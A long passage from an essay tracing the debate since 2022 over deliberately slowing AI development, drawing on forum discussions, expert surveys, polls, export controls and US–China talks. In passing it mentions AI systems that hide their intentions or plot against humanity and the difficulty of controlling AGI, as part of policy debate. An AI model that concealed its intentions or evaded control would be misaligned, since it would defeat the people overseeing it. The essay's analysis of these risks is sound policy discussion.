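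Two smaller groups of about 150 people each answered more direct questions. The first group gave a median chance of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. The second gave a median chance of 10% that this would happen because people could not control AI. The second outcome is one form of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the gap suggests that few respondents had a settled figure in mind. The low response rate adds doubt, since the people who responded may worry about AI more or less than those who did not.

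However, the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was also 5% in the 2016 and 2023 versions of the survey. In autumn 2023, AI Impacts heard from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

The 2023 survey also asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower than the current speed, 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose faster. This question is more useful to anyone hoping to slow AI, and the answers show that the field is almost evenly split, even though the typical researcher thinks there is some risk of extinction.

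One LessWrong user found it striking that so many people saw a substantial chance of AI killing everyone and still worked on it. The user guessed that most of them could not justify this even to themselves. Another user replied that people who cared only about themselves could rationally accept a high chance of death for a low chance of a very large benefit. Grace offered a more hopeful explanation, that people were often convinced intellectually but had not changed how they behaved. She thought it would not be hard to help them act together.

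### Evidence before demands

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, thought Grace overestimated how much support there was. In a comment on LessWrong, he described what he would expect if most scientists and officials thought the danger was high. Governments already spent tens of billions of dollars on their chip industries, and could spend as much on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Leading AI researchers would be applying for safety jobs in huge numbers. Bill Gates, who said he took the danger seriously, would be acting on it, and Elon Musk would have got further when he took his concerns to the American government.

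Since none of this was happening, Shulman concluded that officials and most of the surveyed researchers found the danger too speculative to outweigh the benefits of rapid progress. The 2022 survey gives some support for this, since the researchers' median estimate was a 10% chance that the effects of advanced AI would be extremely good and a 5% chance that they would be extremely bad.

He reasoned similarly about companies. Most spent virtually nothing on AI safety, and a company that won't spend a tiny part of its profits on safety is unlikely to give up those profits altogether. A few important companies did more, but he thought their most powerful staff were still eager to race for the lead. He expected these companies to continue until they were close to catastrophe, or until governments were worried enough to coordinate a slowdown. They could also reasonably fear that if they stopped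 alone, they would lose the ability to help.

Shulman therefore wanted to begin with smaller requests, such as asking companies to pay for research that might demonstrate the dangers with more confidence, or to let outsiders test their models for safety. He wrote that better evidence and arguments could be extremely valuable, but that "pretending you have more support than you do yields incorrect recommendations".

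The spending he cites is good evidence of how little people were doing, but weaker evidence of how they would respond to a serious campaign, because hardly anybody had tried one, as Grace complained. Many of his smaller requests also resemble the proposals of Larsen and colleagues for buying time. He and Grace disagree largely about the order of events, which matters most if the evidence might come too late. Waiting for proof makes sense to someone who expects a model to misbehave visibly well before it is dangerous, but not to someone who expects AI systems to hide their intentions.

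Shulman argued that research could produce proof of the danger sooner. If interpretability tools caught models plotting against humanity, it would become possible to stop companies from building larger ones. A user called Remmelt feared that companies would instead cite the tools as proof that they could find deception, and would feel free to keep building larger models, although AI might kill people in ways the tools could not detect. Shulman replied that being able to show sceptics a real threat would help every approach, including giving up AI entirely. Both effects are possible, and which is stronger probably depends on whether the tools catch a model plotting or give companies a clean result to cite.

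Oliver Habryka thought Shulman overstated how much officials and voters wanted AI. He believed that nobody knew what they wanted, and that opinions were changing too quickly for past behaviour to be a good guide. He had informally asked Uber drivers and people on Twitter and had read discussions on Reddit, and he called all this a terrible sample. Many of the people he came across felt that AI was moving too fast, and some were afraid of killer robots.

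Shulman agreed that the public had some concern but thought it was weak. People worried far more about climate change and nuclear war, and governments had taken significant steps on both, yet countries still produced oil and kept nuclear arsenals. He thought the real obstacle was the opinion of scientists and officials. According to Shulman, Barack Obama asked his scientific advisers what to make of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* towards the end of his presidency, and concluded that it did not need attention because the threat was not immediate. Shulman expected officials to keep putting economic growth and national security first as long as they and their advisers considered public fears confused and politically weak.

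Another commenter replied that governments had restricted genetically modified crops even though public feeling against them had also been weaker than concern about climate change. If so, a campaign to slow AI might not need as much public concern as there was about climate change, at least while the economy did not yet depend on AI.

### Allies with other worries

Alexander had suggested a coalition with people who disliked AI for other reasons, and Remmelt thought one could already be formed. Campaigners for privacy, inclusion and digital democracy opposed the companies' larger models for reasons that didn't depend on believing AI could cause extinction. Remmelt cited a paper co-written by the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which compared language models to "stochastic parrots" and criticised the trend towards larger models for its environmental harm and carelessly chosen training data.

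Shulman did not expect such an alliance to produce the rules that people worried about extinction wanted. He argued that a movement which considers AI takeover nonsense would ask for something like the European Union's privacy law, rather than ask governments to stop a company from spending $10 billion instead of $10 million on chips for a model. Some of its leaders might dislike large models, but given a choice they would choose measures against the harms they believed in. Even a strict privacy law would leave companies free to train on data that AI systems had generated or that users had agreed to share.

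Remmelt put the question to Koen Holtman, who had campaigned for privacy on the early internet in the 1990s. Holtman said the privacy movement had failed to stop companies and governments from collecting everyone's data, but had done better at limiting what they could do with it. He said its members cared much more about what a model did than how large it was, so they would not be natural allies in a campaign for a simple limit on size, but they would support more research on systems that respect human values. He thought people should try to change the direction of AI research instead of its speed, and Remmelt accepted the correction.

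Another commenter saw more common ground, arguing that rules requiring companies to explain how their algorithms reach decisions would help people who worry about discrimination and also create demand for interpretability research. Such a coalition could move money and people towards safer work, which is one of the three things Grace meant by slowing AI. Holtman's experience suggests that a coalition would be much less useful for limiting the largest training runs.

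### Viruses and chips

People arguing about whether governments could be persuaded kept returning to Nate Soares's comparison of AI with gain-of-function research on viruses, which governments had failed to ban even after Covid. John Wentworth had made the same comparison earlier in 2022, in reply to a post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. Critch had proposed that a company developing AGI show surprising abilities to influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation. Wentworth asked how this would lead governments to stop dangerous AI when they had not even banned gain-of-function research.

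Wentworth's question received 139 points, which Critch took as a sign of how the community felt about outsiders. In the comments on Grace's essay, Critch wrote that he had been telling people for years that the danger was easy to understand: something smarter than us can outsmart us and cause trouble. He had explained this to Uber drivers, academics and people he met at social events. He thought LessWrong users tended to dismiss the judgement of people outside their community, and had therefore considered more drastic plans than they would need if others could be relied on to act sensibly.

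Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, called this "hyperbolic and unfair". He said that the whole field of AI governance rested on the idea that outsiders could recognise the danger and were worth working with. Critch replied that he had not meant people like Kokotajlo, but said he had seen one or two dozen people at the core of LessWrong call AI governance researchers delusional or treat them that way. Both could be right, since some people in the community worked on governance while others thought it was hopeless. Habryka did not doubt that outsiders could see the danger, but he worried that many of them then started working on AI capabilities.

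Steven Byrnes pointed out that none of this answered Wentworth. Like Soares, Byrnes thought gain-of-function research should be far easier to stop than AI, and he knew of no powerful group that defended it. Yet governments still paid for it. The American government suspended some funding for the research in 2014 but resumed it in 2017. Byrnes asked for an explanation of this behaviour that also gave some reason to expect a sensible response to AGI.

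One commenter suggested that the research does not look very dangerous to governments, because Covid was terrible for people but mostly left governments more powerful. AI might seem more threatening to them, so the commenter expected them to react to it. The commenter thought it was very uncertain whether they would react helpfully, and that it was therefore worth trying to influence their reaction. Another commenter objected to drawing confident conclusions from one comparison without looking at others, such as cases in which governments had made major efforts to reduce a risk. Byrnes had allowed for this possibility himself, and wanted enough examples to work out how often governments respond well.

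A third commenter thought the American government had already shown it would act on AI when, in October 2022, it restricted the export to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The commenter called this a massive, costly and unprecedented policy, and knew of nothing on a similar scale for gain-of-function research. They guessed that officials saw AI as more disruptive to the world economy and more obviously useful to the military, and that people might find evil robots more frightening than evil germs.

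The export controls are good evidence that a government will accept large costs because of AI. However, they were meant to keep China behind, and did not limit what American companies could build. A government that values AI as a source of power has a reason to deny it to rivals and to want more of it at home. The commenter recognised part of this, and said that some of the suggested reasons gave no cause for optimism about a worldwide ban.

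The controls also showed how hard it is to write a rule about computing power. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, essentially its restricted A100 chip with a slower connection to other chips. A LessWrong reader who was following its sales called it an important test of whether governments could regulate computing power at all. Another reader expected the controls to have little effect on the arrival of AGI, because most research groups already had enough computing power to make dangerous progress on algorithms.

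The American government closed the A800 loophole in October 2023. In December 2025, President Donald Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip. A year later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate he now believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, PBS News reported. The government had shown that it could change a rule to deal with evasion, but also that it would relax a restriction when its priorities changed. An agreement to slow AI would have to withstand both evasion and changing priorities for years.

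### Public opinion after 2022

Grace looked only briefly at opinion polls and found substantial but not overwhelming concern about AI in the United States. She also cited a survey in which a representative sample of British people considered eight common visions of what AI might do. Respondents were more excited than worried about only two of them, an easier life and a longer one. They also felt they had no control over how AI developed.

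Sharmake, a forum user, asked for a poll that offered a choice between slowing AI, speeding it up and staying neutral, with the question worded in several ways. Shulman wanted pollsters to test the other side's arguments too. He noted that a majority may support an expensive programme until they hear about the taxes needed to pay for it. A commenter with polling experience agreed that the wording would matter a great deal, since many people had never thought about the subject and would form an opinion on the spot.

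Polls in 2025 found Americans more concerned about AI than they had been before ChatGPT. In a Pew Research Center survey, half of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37% in 2021, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. In October, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, published a poll in which 64% of adults said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation.

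A Gallup poll that year came closer to what Shulman had asked for, because it mentioned a downside of the rules. Respondents chose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The question did not mention jobs, taxes or China, so support for the rules might fall if opponents raised them in a campaign, though it would have to fall a long way before more people preferred speed.

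Polls do not show how much people care, and elections are a somewhat better test. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reviewed the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry had done poorly, while groups that supported AI safety had done well. It judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though a bill would still need President Trump's signature. But apart from some local races and ballot measures, AI did not seem to have decided how people voted. So Shulman's doubt about the strength of public feeling was still partly justified four years later, even though candidates of both parties now campaigned on AI.

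Some supporters of a pause thought the safety community was wasting this opportunity. One campaigner complained that many effective altruists saw themselves as part of a technocratic elite and did not want to do the humble work of organising the public. People had also been citing Shulman against the campaign. According to the campaigner, Shulman had since explained in a private message that he meant it would be bad for one side to pause alone, which the organisation PauseAI was not proposing.

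### Agreements without a slowdown

Companies have also committed to more than they had in 2022. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month after that deadline.

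This fits Shulman's prediction that companies would agree to scrutiny much sooner than to stopping. An auditor who found something alarming might persuade a company to delay a model, as Larsen and colleagues hoped safety tests would. But safety teams and auditors do not by themselves limit how quickly a company trains its next system, and a company can withdraw from a voluntary commitment if it becomes expensive.

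AI development meanwhile continued rapidly. In the month of the accord, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The best score had been about 5% in July 2025, according to the technology publication QbitAI. In November, Fortune reported that Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed the statement on extinction three years earlier, had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

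Some of the persuasion may have slowed AI a little, though nobody can observe how fast it would have developed if fewer people had been worried. Any such effect was too small to prevent very rapid progress. Grace was more right than her critics on the narrow question of whether people could be convinced, since large majorities of Americans now say they want caution. Shulman argued that such agreement is easy to give. So far it has led to audits and promises but no limit on AI development itself.

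Persuading officials that AGI is near can also backfire. *The AGI awakeness valley of doom* notes that, particularly after *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's widely read 2024 essay series, people increasingly asked whether the American government would "wake up" to AGI. It warns that a government which only half wakes up may race instead of slowing down, because officials might see that AGI could give a country a decisive advantage over its rivals before they accept that nobody knows how to control it. A campaigner who wants restraint would therefore do better to stress the difficulty of controlling AGI than its power.

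### Whether China would go along

Since 2022, the most common argument against safety rules in Washington has been that they would let China win. Scott Alexander, who had worried about China in his own 2022 essay, answered this argument in late 2025 in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He estimated that the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China, which gave it a lead of a year or two. He thought the safety rules then under discussion would add only about 1% to the cost of training a model, and that decisions about selling chips to China would affect the lead far more.

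A rough calculation shows why Alexander considered the cost so small. If a company has 1% less to spend on computing power, a tenfold advantage becomes a 9.9-fold one. When the computing power behind the largest systems grows tenfold every two years, that 1% sets the company back about three days. But a rule could set a company back much further by delaying its work than by adding to its expenses. If regulators held each new model for three months of testing, the delay could use up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of one to two years. His argument therefore works well for testing and disclosure rules that companies can follow while they keep developing, but less well for rules that make them wait.

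He described China as a "fast follower", a country that lets others make the expensive discoveries and then catches up. One answer to a critic who questioned this was that China was not acting as if it expected superintelligence soon. It gave less state support to computing power for AI than it would if this were a high priority. It was also rumoured to be making its AI companies use Chinese chips even when they could get better Western ones, so that it would be self-sufficient in chips a decade later. A government that saw a fair chance of superintelligence within five years would hardly accept worse chips in the meantime. According to the same answer, belief in superintelligence had come from a small movement in Silicon Valley and had only partly spread to Washington, let alone Beijing.

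If this was right, the United States had less reason to hurry, but Chinese leaders also had less reason to sign an agreement to slow down, because they did not yet see what it would protect them from. Grace had suggested telling people in China about the danger, arguing that extinction would be as bad for them as for anyone else. That is still a sensible answer, provided they conclude that AI is dangerous and not merely that it is important.

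In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. In November, President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account of the talks that AI should always remain under human control. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America pointed out that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement.

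In 2022, many people treated China as a country nobody could talk to about AI, and these meetings are evidence against that view. They are much weaker evidence on whether China would accept a limit on AI development or let inspectors verify it, since agreeing that humans should stay in control doesn't commit either side to slow development.

People who want such an agreement disagree about whether the chip controls help. Someone who worked on export control policy argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the United States needs leverage over China before it can hope for a cooperative pause. Another user thought the controls did lasting damage because governments normally keep such measures for pariah states, such as countries that have started an aggressive war. The user argued that using them against a country that has done nothing of the kind gives China and everyone else less to lose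 by becoming a pariah. The controls could give the United States something to offer in a negotiation and still make China less inclined to trust the offer.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whom Grace had thanked for discussing her 2022 essay and who later joined Anthropic, wrote in a 2026 essay that he supported holding back AI development in principle but doubted that it was feasible internationally. His doubt applies most to a long halt, which would need China's agreement and a way to check that both sides were complying. A shorter delay would need neither. If Alexander's estimate of the American lead is about right, the United States could slow its own companies by several months and still be ahead afterwards.

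## Which arguments were new and who changed position

Most of the arguments for slowing AI were older than the 2022 essays. One reader of Otto Barten's *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?* (2020) had followed the debate around the Foresight Institute, a Californian group interested in nanotechnology, since the 1990s. The reader recalled that many people there wanted to regulate and delay dangerous technologies, and that about half the group worried more about AI than about nanotechnology.

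In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a wide audience in *Wired* magazine. He proposed that humanity give up the most dangerous research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. In 2013 MIRI published Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's survey of possible responses to the danger of AGI, which included regulating AGI research and giving it up.

Philosophers had already considered much longer delays. Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on a utilitarian view, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* gives later examples. Toby Ord wanted a "long reflection" before humanity took irreversible steps such as building AGI, and William MacAskill suggested it might last a million years. These philosophers argued that humanity had time to wait, whereas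 the writers of 2022 were asking how to make AI developers wait.

### Barten's call to postpone AGI

Barten, a Dutch engineer, wanted governments to apply the precautionary principle to AGI, so that nobody could build it until the risk had fallen to an acceptable level. He saw two ways to reduce the risk, solving alignment or postponing AGI until it was solved. Nobody knew whether alignment was possible, or possible in time, so he thought people should try both. Companies and universities had little reason to hold back voluntarily, so states would have to make them. He also hoped that the threat of a postponement would push companies to spend more on alignment.

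Barten wrote the post after discussing the idea with Daniel Kokotajlo, who disagreed because he thought that a campaign would alienate AI researchers from the safety community, that useful regulation would be very hard to get, and that delay would build up an overhang. Others told Barten that alignment research was a better use of scarce people, and that a delay might affect only the most careful developers. People raised all five objections again in 2022.

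Several of Barten's answers also reappeared later. He suggested that a separate group could campaign so that safety researchers could stay on good terms with the industry, and Grace suggested much the same two years later. Barten also thought that most people could not contribute to alignment research but could argue for postponement, which resembles the case Larsen and colleagues made for buying time. When a reader wanted to know first whether brakes on technology could work, Barten asked why the brakes needed careful calibration. He thought the worst result would be a shorter postponement than people had hoped for.

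Most of his readers were unconvinced. One asked who would belong to this separate group and what leverage it would have. The reader who had followed the debate since the 1990s thought that restrictions could make a race worse. Some developers would hurry because they thought their rivals were cheating, and others because they thought their rivals were complying and would be easy to overtake. If the work continued in secret, outsiders would also be less likely to notice a fatal mistake in a plan.

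The same reader distrusted any question that began "Should we", because no single "we" can make a decision for the world and enforce it. Grace later objected to the same word but concluded nearly the opposite, that there was more room to act outside one's own group.

Steven Byrnes also replied to Barten. In December 2022, Grace quoted from this reply word for word as an example of the fear that regulation would fail and make enemies. Byrnes had added that the first step should be to get AI researchers thinking about how to plan for AGI, and he wondered whether anyone would still need a treaty after that. He expected researchers who thought the rule was stupid to move to whichever country had not signed.

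Barten asked readers who else was on his side, because holding this view felt lonely. Everyone he had met either did not fear extinction from AI or trusted a technical solution and opposed regulation. This is good evidence that the earlier consensus was real, at least among the people Barten knew. But another reader doubted that any safety researcher opposed halting AGI research in principle, and thought people disagreed only about whether anyone could do it without causing harm.

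### Older arguments and newer ones

The dispute about racing also began before 2022. In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, warned that describing AI development as a race could itself encourage developers to neglect safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*, though in their model somebody always builds AI.

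| Argument | Earliest known statement | What the 2022 essays added |
|---|---|---|
| Governments should postpone AGI | Joy (2000), on giving up whole lines of research; Barten (2020), on AGI itself | Deliberate overregulation, and Grace's list of milder measures |
| People have held back other technologies | Joy (2000), on biological weapons | Examples of valuable civilian technologies |
| AI development need not be an arms race | Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), on the dangers of calling it one | Grace's payoff tables, in which both sides can do best by holding back |
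| People judge delay more harshly than alignment | Rafael Harth (April 2022) | Grace's criticism of the community as a whole |
| Asking for caution is cooperative | Grace (December 2022) | The argument itself |
| Even a short delay is valuable | Barten (2020), in passing | lc's point that each day lengthens everyone's life, and the extra research time that Larsen and colleagues described |
| Outsiders could campaign for delay | Barten (2020) | Grace's extension of the idea to other countries |

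Other people may have made these arguments earlier in conversation, or in writing that few people read. The dates are therefore upper limits.

Grace took some of her examples of restraint from a spreadsheet by Matthijs Maas, who studies how societies hold back technologies. A reader of Barten's post had also noted that religious campaigners slowed stem cell research until scientists found another way to make the cells, and that the anti-nuclear movement probably slowed nuclear power. The reader thought neither case showed the lasting, well-adjusted restraint that AGI would need. Grace's more modest claim was that people often slow valuable technologies, and even clumsy or temporary restraint supports it.

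Harth's *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)* anticipated Grace's complaint about double standards, and her essay links to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky had challenged people interested in policy to get gain-of-function research banned before they moved on to AGI. Harth asked in reply whether one could equally tell alignment researchers to solve an easier problem first.

A reader replied that MIRI had done exactly this by working on simplified puzzles such as "tiling agents", which concern how a machine could trust an improved version of itself. The reader thought a ban on gain-of-function research would likewise involve many of the same difficulties as a ban on AGI. Harth answered that nobody else had waited for MIRI to solve its puzzles before starting work on alignment, and that campaigners might begin on AI too late if they had to spend eight years on viruses first.

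Another comment in that discussion pointed out how little effort the community had put into a ban on gain-of-function research. Even if banning AGI research were half as hard as alignment, and banning gain-of-function research a tenth as hard as that, the commenter doubted that the community's efforts so far would have achieved the virus ban, which would be only a twentieth as hard as alignment. This weakens Yudkowsky's test as evidence about what the community could achieve, but it doesn't resolve Byrnes's puzzle about why governments kept paying for the research.

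Grace's claim that caution is cooperative is the argument most likely to have been new. Kokotajlo and Barten had discussed whether a campaign would alienate AI researchers, but they treated this as a practical problem. Grace made it a moral question, and her argument was new to Lizka of the Effective Altruism Forum. Kerry Vaughan had come close to this argument a few months earlier by openly blaming the AI companies for the danger.

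### Changes of mind before ChatGPT

The clearest record of someone changing position before ChatGPT's release is a comment under lc's essay from April 2022. The commenter had for years opposed calling for a ban, mainly because it would antagonise the industry, but now thought that a well-coordinated group should try to persuade AGI researchers to stop. The commenter was probably Kokotajlo, whose first objection to Barten had been the same.

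The commenter gave two reasons. By April 2022, their median estimate for AGI had moved from about 2040 to about 2030. They had also assumed that slowing AI would get easier as AGI approached, because frightening demonstrations and warning shots would alert people to the danger, but they no longer expected this. These changes undermine a plan to win over the industry gradually and ask for restraint later, since there would be less time to persuade anyone and the best moment to ask might never come.

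Neither reason shows that the industry would respond well to a campaign. In 2020 Kokotajlo had told Barten that he might change his mind on that point if research showed that pressure for a postponement would lead companies and universities to fund more safety work. If he wrote the 2022 comment, he changed his mind without mentioning any such research. He may have thought that offending the industry would do as much harm as before, but that the alternative had become much worse.

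Larsen and colleagues announced in November 2022 that they had changed their minds within a few months about where alignment researchers should work. They explained at length why they now favoured buying time but said little about what had prompted the change. Their main argument, that a delay gives every researcher more time, did not depend on anything that had happened in 2022. They assumed that AGI would arrive in five to fifteen years but did not say that they had recently expected it later. They also thought that a year of alignment research aided by advanced AI might be worth five to ten times as much as a year in 2022. That is a reason to favour a delay shortly before AGI arrives, but someone could have believed it years earlier.

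The essay's acknowledgments list four people who gave feedback, including Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy whose forecasts of AI progress were widely read. The people who are on record as changing position were therefore in touch with one another, so their changes are weaker evidence than the same number of independent changes.

Some others who spoke up in 2022 had not changed their minds. Barten commented on Grace's essay that he agreed with her completely and had since 2020. He had concluded then that the rationalist and effective altruist communities offered little support for his position, mostly because their members wanted the future that advanced AI might bring. One of lc's readers had always found the idea obvious.

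### What people recalled later

Grace wrote in December 2022 that dismissing the idea of slowing AI seemed like an error to her "and lately, to a bunch of other people". She also wrote that people tended to move towards her views when she argued with them in person. She had been having these conversations for months, so many of them must have taken place before ChatGPT was released. But she didn't name any of the people, and someone who changes their view in conversation may not act differently afterwards.

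LessWrong invites readers to review posts a year after they appear and vote on whether they have lasting value. One reviewer of Grace's essay, apparently Oliver Habryka, wrote that "I and a lot of other people" had greatly changed their strategy at about the time it was published, and that slowing AI had become a much more common goal. He found it hard to tell how influential the essay had been in this, but his best guess was "very".

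He had read a draft about a year and a half earlier, so around mid-2022, and had hesitated over its main proposal. Looking back, he thought his hesitation had been partly right. He still accepted most of Grace's arguments, but the people he had since seen trying to slow AI often relied on rhetoric and violated principles he cared about. He considered technological progress the main reason for humanity's success, and thought this should create a very strong presumption against stopping almost any technology.

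If this was Habryka, he had probably accepted part of the case before ChatGPT, and his later regret was about a danger he had seen from the start. When Habryka criticised Larsen and colleagues' essay in a November 2022 comment, he already valued buying time in his own career and feared that campaigners would exaggerate.

Other reviewers also thought the essays had mattered. One wrote that Grace had gone against the prevailing story and helped to change it. Another called the proposal in lc's essay blindingly obvious, but said that for too long people had not felt able to discuss it. That reviewer credited lc with speaking up before Yudkowsky, whose March 2023 magazine article did more of the same. These impressions are useful because the reviewers were present at the time. But people who found an essay important are the most likely to review it, and after a year they may have forgotten what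 they believed before.

Another LessWrong user described a conversation with Yudkowsky in July 2021, in which the user wished people could make it embarrassing to work on either AI capabilities or gain-of-function research (the user could not remember which). As far as the user recalled, Yudkowsky replied that human psychology did not work that way. The user now disagreed, and thought embarrassment depends much more on the surrounding culture. For example, many people find the genetic engineering of humans distasteful, but they might have found it exciting if history had gone slightly differently.

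This is weak evidence about Yudkowsky because it rests on one person's uncertain memory of a brief exchange. It is better evidence about the user, who had come to think that stigma could work and gave an example much like Grace's.

One commenter had changed position for a reason unrelated to timelines. They now thought that extra resources increased research progress much less than they had believed in 2016. They still expected a billion dollars spent well on safety to achieve more than taking a billion away from chip making, but said that spending it well was the hard part. Many historical advances had come from a few people, they argued, and a sudden increase in funding could fill a field with fake work. They were more interested in hiring especially productive researchers away from dangerous projects. This doubt about what extra funding can achieve is a good reason to reconsider slowing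 AI, because much of the case against it assumed that the same effort would be better spent on speeding up alignment.

### The public calls of March 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. It called for all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the letter, as did Elon Musk. Grace had thanked two of the institute's founders, Jaan Tallinn and Anthony Aguirre, in her essay for discussion or encouragement, but this does not show that the essay led to the letter.

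A week later, on 29 March, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He also wanted a limit on the computing power that anyone could use to train a system, with the limit falling as algorithms improved. He had not signed the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little.

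This was a smaller change of belief than it may seem. In June 2022 Yudkowsky had argued that restraint by the leading companies would only postpone the danger unless progress stopped everywhere. In March 2023 he asked for something close to a worldwide stop, because he now thought it was worth asking the public for one. Governments had still not banned gain-of-function research, so his test from the year before remained unmet.

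He gave part of the explanation in the article. Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard AGI might cause extinction, they often said that perhaps nobody should build it. This gave him a little hope, because he found it saner than what he had heard from the industry in twenty years. Critch and Grace had described similar reactions from strangers in 2022. By the spring of 2023, many more people had used a chatbot and had a reason to listen.

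MIRI also changed its priorities later, announcing in January 2024 that policy and public communication would come before its technical research. Kokotajlo left OpenAI that year and went on to lead the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. In 2026 he appeared on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast that Lawfare produces with the University of Texas, as a proponent of "AI 2040: Plan A", a set of policies for delaying superintelligence.

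### People who did not move

Rohin Shah objected to a draft of Grace's essay and posted the same objections, lightly edited, under the published version. Carl Shulman still wanted better evidence first, and Karnofsky still expected careful developers to keep building AI.

In 2020 and again in April 2022, Byrnes gave much the same warning about making enemies. He had never objected to the researchers stopping, so it would be misleading to call him an opponent of delay itself. Scott Alexander is also hard to classify, because he said in 2023 that he had never meant to come out against slowing AI.

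Emrik, by contrast, soon lost some of their early enthusiasm for buying time. Others continued to disagree. One OpenAI employee later defended a colleague's right to criticise AI development but would not support a pause or a ban. The employee thought these would deny people the benefits of AI, break promises and leave an overhang.

Support for the most drastic proposals stayed limited even among people who worried about AI. *What if we just didn't build AGI?* (2025) still described those who wanted to refrain from building it as a "concerned minority", and named Yudkowsky, PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute among them. There was more support for keeping the option open. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about restraint, especially between countries, but argues against dismissing an extraordinary effort to achieve it, because political will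 could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. Grace had similarly asked people in 2022 to think about the idea before ruling it out.

### Essays, timelines or ChatGPT

ChatGPT cannot explain the changes that people recorded before its release. The commenter under lc's essay had changed position by April 2022, and Larsen and colleagues had by early November. ChatGPT may explain much of what came later. The large change of strategy that Habryka apparently described took place around the publication of Grace's essay, three weeks after ChatGPT came out, so people who lived through both could not easily separate their effects. ChatGPT and GPT-4 also gave campaigners a public that had seen the technology for itself, which the essays could not do.

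Shorter timelines are the explanation with the best direct testimony, but that testimony comes from one person. There is some evidence that other people's timelines were getting shorter too. In August 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, and she now gave a 15% chance that it would arrive by 2030. If many people in the community made a similar change, they also expected to have about ten fewer years to solve alignment.

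Timelines alone do not determine whether someone supports slowing AI, though. A person who expects AGI sooner sees less time to solve alignment but also less time to pass laws. Cotra's new median was still later than the date that had led the commenter under lc's essay to change position. Kokotajlo said in 2025 that his timelines had lengthened by about a year, after shortening between 2020 and 2024, and he continued to support delay.

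Growing pessimism about alignment probably mattered too. lc and Harth both started from the pessimism in Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" post. If the people who had worked longest on alignment expected it to fail, others had less reason to rely on it alone. This pessimism is hard to separate from shorter timelines, because having less time to solve alignment can make it look hopeless.

The essays made the subject easier to discuss. LessWrong readers gave Grace's essay more than 550 points, and two copies on the Effective Altruism Forum received about 420 more between them. Readers told lc and Vaughan that they already agreed, or that they agreed but somebody else should say so. For such people, an essay could change what they were willing to say without changing what they believed. Even the commenter who had changed position before April 2022 did not credit lc for the change, but used the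 essay as an occasion to announce it.

It is difficult to tell whether people changed their minds or only became more willing to say what they already believed. In 2023 some campaigners for a halt accused people in the AI safety community of publicly supporting milder policies while privately believing that all progress towards AGI should stop. Another supporter of strong rules had often heard that people in AI governance also wanted such rules but were not allowed to say so. If these accounts are right, public statements understated support for slowing AI well after 2022, and may have done so before.

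The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX also makes it harder to tell from the dates why people changed position. FTX had been one of the effective altruism movement's largest sources of money, and it failed in November 2022, the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a comment on Grace's essay, Habryka named both FTX and OpenAI as examples of the community trusting others too much. Such disappointment could have made an alliance with friendly AI companies less attractive, but nobody whose change of position is on record gave it as a reason.

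The record from before ChatGPT covers four people. Three of them wrote together and received feedback from a man who was probably the fourth. Linch had estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers. Nobody appears to have polled the AI safety community in early 2022 about slowing AI, so there is no baseline for later surveys.
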